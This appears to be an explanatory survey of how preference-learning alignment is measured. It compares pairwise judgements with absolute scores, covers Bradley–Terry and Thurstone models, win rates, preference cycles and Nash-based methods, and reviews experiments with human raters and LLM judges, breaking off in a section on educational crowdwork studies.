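# Pairwise preference judgements, absolute scores and the automatic metrics used to measure alignment

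## What is being measured, and the two ways to ask

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. After its first training, on a huge amount of mostly internet text, it can continue passages but does not reliably help users, so developers train it further. In much of this further training, people or other language models mark the better of two answers to the same request, and the model learns to write answers more like the marked ones. Researchers call this preference learning. It is one of the main methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want.

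It is hard to measure whether the training worked because many requests, such as those for a travel article or advice about a difficult colleague, have no answer key. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cites earlier studies in which ROUGE tracked human judgements of summaries poorly. Exam-style tests also miss the improvement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compares LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, with Vicuna-7B, a smaller model trained on conversations. They scored 47.0% and 47.1% respectively on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but averaged 2.61 and 6.00 when GPT-4 marked their answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

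Researchers can ask a judge, human or machine, to assess answers in two ways. In a pairwise judgement, the judge decides which of two answers to the same prompt is better. An absolute score is a number the judge gives to one answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10. Many papers call this pointwise scoring.

### How a model learns from preferences

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two answers, and a label on the answer the rater preferred. Raters sometimes see more than two answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank four to nine answers, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs.

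A reward model turns such pairs into numbers. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, which returns a single number *r* for a prompt and an answer. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\,(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's number rises above the other's. (The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which derives the probability of winning from a difference in strength.) Since only the difference enters, adding 5 to the reward of every answer changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, so that the model answers written by their raters average 0. A reward therefore looks like an absolute score, but it comes from comparisons and its zero is a convention.

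In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model which solves the RLHF problem perfectly already carries a reward inside it:

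$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the trained model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, divided by the same probability for the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the starting model. A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO substitutes this expression for *r* in the loss above and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Each step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with larger changes when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

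A simple way to evaluate a trained model is to count how many held-out pairs it orders correctly. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) object in *Preference learning made easy* that the model may hardly ever write the answers in those pairs. Measuring how good its own answers are requires sampling some and showing them to a judge.

### What "alignment" means in these papers

Ouyang and colleagues use the well-known definition of an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Their main measure is how often hired raters prefer the model's answers, which is much narrower than that definition. They acknowledge that this approach aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly some 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

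The team did not measure honesty, because that would have meant comparing what a model states with what it believes, and they had no way to establish what it believes. They measured truthfulness instead, by counting invented facts and by using a benchmark of common misconceptions. Harm was also hard to measure. Raters at first marked whether an output was potentially harmful, but this required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text, so the team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

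A model can improve on one of these properties without improving on the others. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, but InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias. Zheng and colleagues write that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict.

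These judgements don't cover how a model behaves as an agent. In InstructGPT's training, each episode is one prompt and one response, and exchanges in MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, have at most two turns. A judge who reads such answers learns nothing about what a model does when it runs code or sends messages over many steps. When a preference-learning paper reports better alignment, the safest reading is that a judge liked the answers more, mostly because they were more helpful.

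### One prompt, judged twice

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. Answers A and B both begin, "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, rinse it in cold water and wash the shirt with detergent." Answer A continues, "Keep it out of the dryer until the mark has gone, because heat sets it." Answer B continues, "Then dry and iron it as you normally would."

A rater who sees both answers will probably choose A, because A's warning exposes the fault in B. If the same rater sees each answer alone and marks it out of 10, B looks sensible, and both may well get an 8. A stricter rater might give A a 6 and B a 5. If the stricter rater marks only A and the first rater marks only B, B wins by 8 to 6, although neither rater thinks B is better.

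The comparison also doesn't show how much better A is, or whether either answer is good. The verdict "A is better" would be the same if B had recommended boiling the shirt in bleach, or if both answers had been useless and A slightly less so.

Papers combine individual verdicts into a win rate, the share of prompts on which the model's answer beats that of a baseline, which is a fixed model or fixed set of answers. A tie usually counts as half a win, so 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses on 100 prompts give a win rate of 60%. Baselines vary a lot. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries written by people, while Ouyang and colleagues used one of their own partly trained models because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared. The choice of baseline affects how a win rate should be interpreted. With GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO model won about 61%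 of the time against human summaries of Reddit posts and 36% against the reference summaries of news articles. The model had trained only on Reddit posts, so the news task was less familiar, but the baseline was also different, and the win rates alone don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score other models' answers. The pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider qualities including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, to ignore the answers' order and length, and to give a short explanation before choosing A, B or a tie. Their scoring prompt lists the same qualities and asks for a number from 1 to 10. Scales and rules for ties differ between papers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 100, and its pairwise prompt permits a tie only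 between answers that are "truly indistinguishable". Zheng and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and also record a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict, so the number of ties depends partly on the procedure.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge, and it can guide comparisons as well as scoring. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave rubrics to a small judge model, Qwen 3 4B, that was choosing between two answers. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 95% on safety questions but fell from 95% to 93% on ordinary chat. Their explanation is that safety verdicts follow a policy, which a checklist can spell out.

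Scores can also be converted into comparisons, although a single pairwise verdict is not enough to recover the two scores. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

### From human raters to LLM judges

The early RLHF papers relied on human raters. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate such references. Their feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the win rates by about five points, but their best model still won about 65% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also used human comparisons in 2022, and both teams collected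 ratings on a 7-point scale as well.

The change to model judges came in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and price was a major reason. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) obtained 1,000 simulated judgements for $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. A plain GPT-4 prompt agreed with their human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (66%). Zheng and colleagues found a similar match a month later. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

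The DPO paper from the same months shows both the appeal of replacing human raters with a model and how easily the prompt could change the result. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for their main results and checked it against people on three comparisons, each against summaries from PPO at its best setting. In the comparison that tested DPO, human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the post better, and 54% of the time when it also asked which was more concise. The team adopted the second prompt because they had seen that GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

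LLM judges have since become routine. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of research on long-form text generation, found them in half of the papers its annotators reviewed by hand. It also found that the share of long-form papers with any human evaluation was falling. The share of papers that checked the LLM judge against human judgements of the same quality was 4% at the 2023 EMNLP conference, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

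### The usual case for each format

People who favour comparison often argue that raters find choosing easier than grading. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave this as their main reason for asking people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In practice, they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also ran an experiment in which a program that knew the true reward gave the learning algorithm either comparisons or exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither format was consistently better on Atari. This experiment doesn't test the claim about human raters, because a program can apply a scale consistently.

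*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) chooses comparisons over absolute scores, which it describes as subjective and inconsistently scaled. The 8 and the 6 for the wine stain have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues also expect absolute scores to change more than comparisons when one judge model replaces another.

Comparison is also supposed to pick up small differences because, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCAN*, a judge that sees two answers can find where they differ and decide which difference matters most. They tried to give the same advantage to a judge that scores one answer at a time by having it first compare several sample answers to the question and draw up weighted criteria from the differences. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and to 70% when the judge also saw a sample answer with its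 evaluation. A judge that scores single answers can therefore get at least part of the benefit of comparison.

Unlike a plain pairwise choice, an absolute score can show how much better one output is than another. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that a choice between two clips leaves this out, and asks raters for a strength of preference instead. This method falls between pairwise choice and absolute scoring, since the rater still sees a pair.

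The most concrete argument for scoring is that it needs fewer judgements. Scoring *n* models takes *n* judgements per prompt, while comparing every model with every other in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1). Wang and colleagues tested 21 models on 3,343 prompts, for which scoring needs about 70,000 judgements and full comparison about 1.4 million. The argument is much weaker when every model is compared only with a single baseline, as in most preference-learning papers, because the number of comparisons then also grows linearly with the number of models.

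Some tasks need a fixed standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies how well LLM judges grade students' mathematics, gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback as examples. A student wants to know how many marks a proof earns, and being told that it is better than a classmate's is little help.

These lists of advantages don't show which format measures better in a given case. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), language models judged how strongly texts showed qualities such as grandstanding. Single scores tended to match the human labels better than pairwise prompts did, and at lower cost, even though the labels were themselves pairwise comparisons. Comparisons helped only when the researchers fine-tuned the models.

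## What the mathematics says about comparisons and scores

Scores are easy to convert into comparisons, but converting comparisons into scores requires a theory of how judges make errors. Psychologists had such a theory long before language models existed.

### From verdicts to strengths

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to place handwriting samples or children's drawings on a scale of excellence without asking anyone for a number. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair repeatedly. Each sample makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and Thurstone spaced the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A sample wins when it makes the better impression at that moment. The law is

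$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here *S* is a sample's typical value, σ is the spread of its impressions, and *r* is the correlation between the two samples' fluctuations. *x*₁₂ is the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins, converted to standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 0.52 for 70%). The simplest version assumes equal spreads and no correlation, so the distance between two samples is proportional to *x*₁₂.

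The correlation *r* captures one of the usual arguments for comparison. A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual. The generosity common to both judgements cancels out of the difference, but it would raise an absolute score in full. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse and so exaggerates the gap. For complex items such as handwriting, he thought it safe to set *r* to zero.

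Machine learning researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each competitor has a single strength *s*, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The competitors can be answers, as in a reward model, or whole language models, as on a leaderboard.

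Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 70/30 ≈ 2.33. Under the Bradley-Terry model, strength differences add, so odds multiply, and the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5. That is a win probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 78%. Thurstone's simplest model also gives about 78%, so the choice between the two models hardly matters in this example.

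An Elo score, named after the chess rating system, is the strength *s* multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174. On this scale, a gap of 100 points corresponds to a win probability of 64%. In the example, A is 70.4 points above B and B is 147.2 above C, so A is 217.6 above C. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for a reward.

For ten competitors, the model needs only nine free numbers to describe the probabilities for all 45 pairs, including pairs that never met. This requires a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath point out that it goes well beyond transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If A in fact beat C 65% of the time, the three results would still be transitive, but no set of strengths could reproduce them.

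### When a comparison beats a score

A score from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.6 bits of information, while a choice between two items carries at most one. Scores also seem to contain the comparisons, since anyone can sort the items by score afterwards. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information to it. Asking for scores would therefore seem to be at least as good as asking for comparisons.

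That argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring each and then checking which score is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave each task to 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker to a scoring or comparison version. To make the results comparable, they turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

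| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
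| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster on every task, with time measured for the whole task rather than for each judgement. The benefit varied a lot, though. Workers who estimated distances between cities in numbers ordered them little better than chance, while taglines showed almost no difference between the two methods. Taglines and search results are the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers. They have no correct answer, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed with one another. Comparing reduced that rate by only two percentage points for taglines and five for search results.

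Fewer errors per judgement don't settle the matter, because each comparison still yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how well the best possible method could recover the items' true qualities from each kind of data. In their model, a score is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reveals only which of two items comes out higher after noise with standard deviation σ_o has been added to the difference. With *n* judgements spread evenly over *d* items, the worst-case mean squared error per item for scores is

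$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

and for comparisons it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

where *B* is a limit on how far any item's quality can be from the average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

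The factor *d*/*n* appears in every expression, so it cancels in the ratio of the two errors. The better format therefore depends on the noise and the range of qualities, and collecting more judgements of both kinds doesn't change which one it is. Comparisons are better if their noise is low enough.

The theorem gives only loose limits on how low that is. Since κ is never above 1/4, the formulas guarantee a win for comparison only when scores are at least about nine times as noisy as comparisons. They guarantee a win for scoring only when the noise in scores is below about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Most real cases probably fall between these limits.

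The result also depends on the noise being independent and equally large for every item, and on the analyst knowing σ_o and *B*. It assumes that no rater is consistently harsh or lenient, which leaves out one of the most common complaints about absolute scores.

Comparisons can also be too consistent. When the noise is tiny relative to the differences in quality, κ approaches zero and the upper limit on the error grows. This is because Thurstone's method estimates distances from inconsistency in the judgements, so if A beats B every time, the gap between them could be modest or enormous.

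Which items are compared with each other also matters. A chain of comparisons has to connect all the items, or the scores of separate groups can't be put on a common scale. Shah and colleagues' limit on the total error grows with the square of the number of items when every pair is compared equally often, but with the cube when only a single pair connects two halves of the items.

Shah and colleagues then returned to three of the tasks and estimated the true values from five workers at a time, repeating this 100 times. For city distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). Their error was also lower for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but slightly higher for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). The last two differences are small beside the variation between repetitions, which had standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.30. Comparisons recovered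 the order of the items better on all three tasks. Based on these results, Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgements in both formats on items whose true values are known, estimating the noise in each, and then choosing a format.

### Why preference data lead to a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath consider the case where the only data are preferences, each consisting of a prompt, an answer from the model, an answer from a baseline, and a verdict. They ask which ways of turning such data into one number for the model make sense, and set two conditions.

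Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and the baseline each have only one possible answer. It requires the model's number to be *h*(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer and *h* is some strictly increasing function, so a model whose answer is more likely to win must get a higher number.

Prevalence-consistency requires everything to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 with probability *a* and like model 2 with probability 1 − *a*, its number must be *a* times the number for model 1 plus 1 − *a* times the number for model 2. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

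Their proposition is that a measure meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer from the model and *y*₀ an answer from the baseline. When *h* leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The proof treats any collection of prompts as a mixture of single prompts, so prevalence-consistency splits the measure into a weighted sum with one term per prompt. The same step splits each term by the model's possible answers, and then by the baseline's. Each remaining term involves one prompt and two fixed answers, and preference-consistency sets its value to *h*(*p*). Adding the weighted terms gives the formula. For example, if a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and these answers win 90% and 20%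 of their comparisons respectively, the model's win rate must be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs violates prevalence-consistency because it weights answers by how often they appear in a dataset rather than by how often the model writes them. The DPO training loss has a similar weakness. Zhang and Ranganath show that this loss can improve while the win rate falls. This can happen, for instance, when training makes the model better at ranking the pairs in the dataset but also more likely to write bad answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Choosing the version of a model with the lowest loss may therefore not give the highest win rate.

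Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. The model's average reward minus the baseline's therefore belongs to the family, with *h* as the log-odds. If real preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, this equality fails and average reward loses its justification.

The proposition is correct, but it assumes that preferences are all there is to measure. A mean score out of 10 fails preference-consistency almost by definition, because it doesn't depend on a preference probability, so the result can't show that comparisons measure quality better than scores do. Prevalence-consistency also excludes measures a developer might reasonably want, such as performance on the worst 1% of prompts.

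The choice of *h* is also open, and it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins with probability 60% on every prompt, while another wins with probability 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the rest. The first has the higher win rate, 60% to 57%. If *h* is the log-odds, the second scores much higher, with an average of 1.43 to the first's 0.41.

The baseline is also a choice, and it can reverse a ranking even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three possible answers, weak, middling and strong, whose strengths are 0, log 2 and log 9. A steady model always gives the middling answer. An erratic model gives the weak answer two-thirds of the time and the strong answer one-third of the time.

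| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Win rate in a direct contest | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Win rate against the weak answer | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Win rate against the strong answer | 18.2% | 23.3% |

Munos and colleagues used the example to show that average reward and win rate can disagree. The last two rows follow from the same strengths. The steady model looks better against a weak baseline, and the erratic model looks better against a strong one.

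### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose a judge scores two models, A and B, on five prompts. A gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and B gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9. A wins four of the five prompts, a win rate of 80%, but B has the higher mean, 5.8 to 5.0. The win rate gives A's eight-point loss on the last prompt the same weight as each one-point win.

Which figure is more useful depends on what the points mean. If the 1 stands for dangerous medical advice, a developer would want the mean, or better still the 1 itself. The mean is misleading if the judge gave the 9 because of the formatting. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that discarding the size of the gap loses information only if the judge's scores measured it. In a public sample of 480 answers that Sood reanalysed, the small model GPT-4.1-nano had given 61% the same score, 0.85, so there was little information about the size of gaps to lose.

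Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, because comparisons discard magnitude, no algorithm that sees only which answer won can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. Two developers can agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so they produce identical data and still want different models. This is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's proposition, because a win rate can be the only sensible summary of preference data even when those data contain too little information to identify the best model.

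Bradley–Terry infers the size of the gap between two answers from how often people prefer one to the other. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), this would work if researchers had many comparisons of each pair, all from people with the same underlying values. Real datasets usually contain one verdict per pair, from a varied group. Whitfill and Slocum argue that even with perfect data, the frequency of choice would show how easily people can see a difference, not how much it matters. In the first of their two cases, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns similar gaps to the two pairs.

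Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, in which no money changed hands, and raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The stated values can differ widely between pairs that would each count as one win. In one pair, a proper answer to a question about data structures was compared with a reply that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the value was 6.34. In another, two accurate answers about the nuclear family differed mainly in formality, and the value was 0.13.

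A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen any amounts, but the result is evidence that the amounts were more than noise. The method keeps the side-by-side comparison and recovers some of the magnitude.

A win rate also doesn't show whether answers meet a minimum standard. Suppose two answers both tell a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of a painkiller, and the judge picks the one that is better written. If this happened on every prompt, the winning model would have a win rate of 100% even though all its answers were harmful. Bradley–Terry strengths don't help, because lowering all of them equally leaves every win probability the same. Sood therefore considers pairwise wins insufficient on their own when a decision depends on a safety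 threshold. Telling the judge to call such pairs ties would lower the win rate to 50%, but two excellent answers can also tie.

### Cycles

A single strength per competitor always produces a ranking from best to worst. Preferences sometimes don't. Here are three models and a judge whose scores are perfectly accurate:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
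| Model B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Model C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 2 and 3, and C beats A on prompts 1 and 2, so each model beats the next in the cycle with a win rate of 67%. No set of strengths can match these results, because A would have to be above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models equal strength and predicts 50% for every pair. Their mean scores are also equal.

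The numbers in the table come from Munos and colleagues, who treat the columns as three people instead of three prompts. With that reading, the table is an example of the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, in which each person ranks the options consistently but the majority preferences form a cycle. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that any judge was confused. Experiments are needed to find out how often LLM judges produce cycles of their own.

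*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper requires only that a reward model give the higher number to whichever of two answers the majority prefers. If no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The paper also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three answers is enough to detect any cycle.

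By one estimate, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. If at least three people draw their rankings at random from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With hundreds of answers of similar quality, a cycle somewhere is unsurprising and may involve only near-ties. The theorem gives no estimate of how often cycles affect the top of a real ranking.

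Munos and colleagues prove that when no set of strengths matches the preferences, the best-fitting strengths depend on how often each answer appears in the data. A competitor's Elo score can therefore change when the mix of opponents changes, even if the competitor itself does not. Checking whether real leaderboard votes fit the formula well enough to avoid this requires data.

### Looking for a model that no rival beats

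One response is to stop assigning strengths and treat preference as a game between two players. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy π, meaning the set of probabilities with which a language model writes its possible answers, that does best against its most dangerous rival:

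$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so none can guarantee a win rate above 50%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that some policy does guarantee 50%, so no rival beats it more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching, and is also called a von Neumann winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits a 2023 paper by Wang and co-authors with being the first to consider this form of the learning problem.

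In rock–paper–scissors, the solution is to play each move a third of the time. Similarly, a system that sent each prompt at random to one of the three models in the table would win half its contests against each of them. Liu and colleagues show that, when there are no exact ties, the solution is a single answer whenever one answer beats every other by a majority, even if there are cycles among the others. Otherwise, the solution mixes at least three answers.

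Munos and colleagues see mixing answers as an advantage, because a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer never serves people who would have preferred another. They give a case with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, where a tiny shift in those numbers makes the reward-maximising model switch entirely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium still gives each answer about one-third of the time. Mixing is more attractive for questions of taste than for questions of fact, where users have little use for a variety of answers.

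In practice, the model being trained writes one answer, a rival writes another, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the reward. In one version of the method, the rival is a blend of the current model and its starting point. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this penalty also ensures the game has exactly one equilibrium.

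Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, apply the same idea without further training. They sample *N* answers to a prompt, compare every pair with a preference model, and solve a linear program to find the mixture of answers that, according to the model, no sampled answer beats more than half the time. The system then draws its reply from that mixture.

The duality gap measures success. It is zero at the equilibrium and would be 0.10 if the best possible rival won 55% of the time. With enough samples, the gap is at most three times the preference model's typical error multiplied by a measure of how rarely the original model writes the answers that matter. There is also a proof that no method can improve on this product by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so extra samples can't make up for an inaccurate preference model.

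## Experiments with human raters

Shah and colleagues' theorem shows that the choice of format depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, and only experiments with people can measure that noise. Most of these experiments measure reliability, the degree to which raters agree with one another or with their own earlier judgements. Validity is the degree to which the judgements track the quality that the researcher wants to measure. Raters who all mistake length for quality give reliable judgements that aren't valid. Researchers can measure reliability without knowing the right answer, so studies of open-ended text nearly always report it and seldom report accuracy.

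### Studies in which comparison improved agreement

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow (2010) ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, people rated single texts on a scale. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, phrases meant to pick out one picture from a set of furniture or faces, and Wikipedia introductions in which software had chosen how to refer to people.

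Belz and Kow measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares the raters' rankings and runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They also counted how many pairs of systems differed significantly.

| Task and quality | Raters (scores / preferences) | Agreement, scores | Agreement, preferences | Significant differences, scores | Significant differences, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
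| Wikipedia, clarity | 10 / 10 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 10 / 10 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 22 / 22 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 22 / 22 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Pictures, clarity | 8 / 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 8 / 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

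Agreement about clarity improved on all three tasks, while agreement about fluency or readability barely changed. The extra significant differences for forecasts and pictures are weaker evidence, because the preference versions had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many trials. The Wikipedia task had 300 trials in both versions. It was the only task in which raters compared every system with the same baseline, the human-written original, as in a typical win rate. Belz and Kow suggest the shared baseline may partly explain why the task's fluency results got slightly worse.

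The picture task also shows that people can disagree about scores while agreeing about order. The eight raters who scored single phrases used a slider with no numbers, and their scores depended more on the rater than on the system. Yet their fluency rankings agreed with one another slightly more than those of the raters who compared phrases.

Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, had 100 online raters use both formats to judge how human-like a talking avatar's gestures were in short videos. Each rater judged ten pairs of videos twice, once by choosing between the two and once by scoring each from 1 to 5. Half the raters started with choices and half with scores. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in judgements comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise, was 0.77 for choices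 and 0.62 for scores. Both figures describe the average of 12 raters. A single rater is much less reliable, and chance-corrected agreement was only 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for scores.

Choosing took about 25 seconds a page and scoring took 31, although raters could play both videos at once only when choosing. The video rankings from the two formats were similar but far from identical, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. Noise in both sets of judgements would lower that figure even if both formats measured the same thing. Choices and scores led to the same conclusions about the systems that produced the gestures. Although 56% of raters preferred choosing, that share did not differ significantly from half.

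Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, tested crowdworkers on two kinds of schoolwork. About 40 people judged short answers to reading questions, either by marking a single answer correct or incorrect or by choosing the more correct of two. About 250 people judged recordings of pupils reading aloud, either by putting one recording into one of two categories or by choosing the more expressive of two. Henkel and Hills used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

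$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

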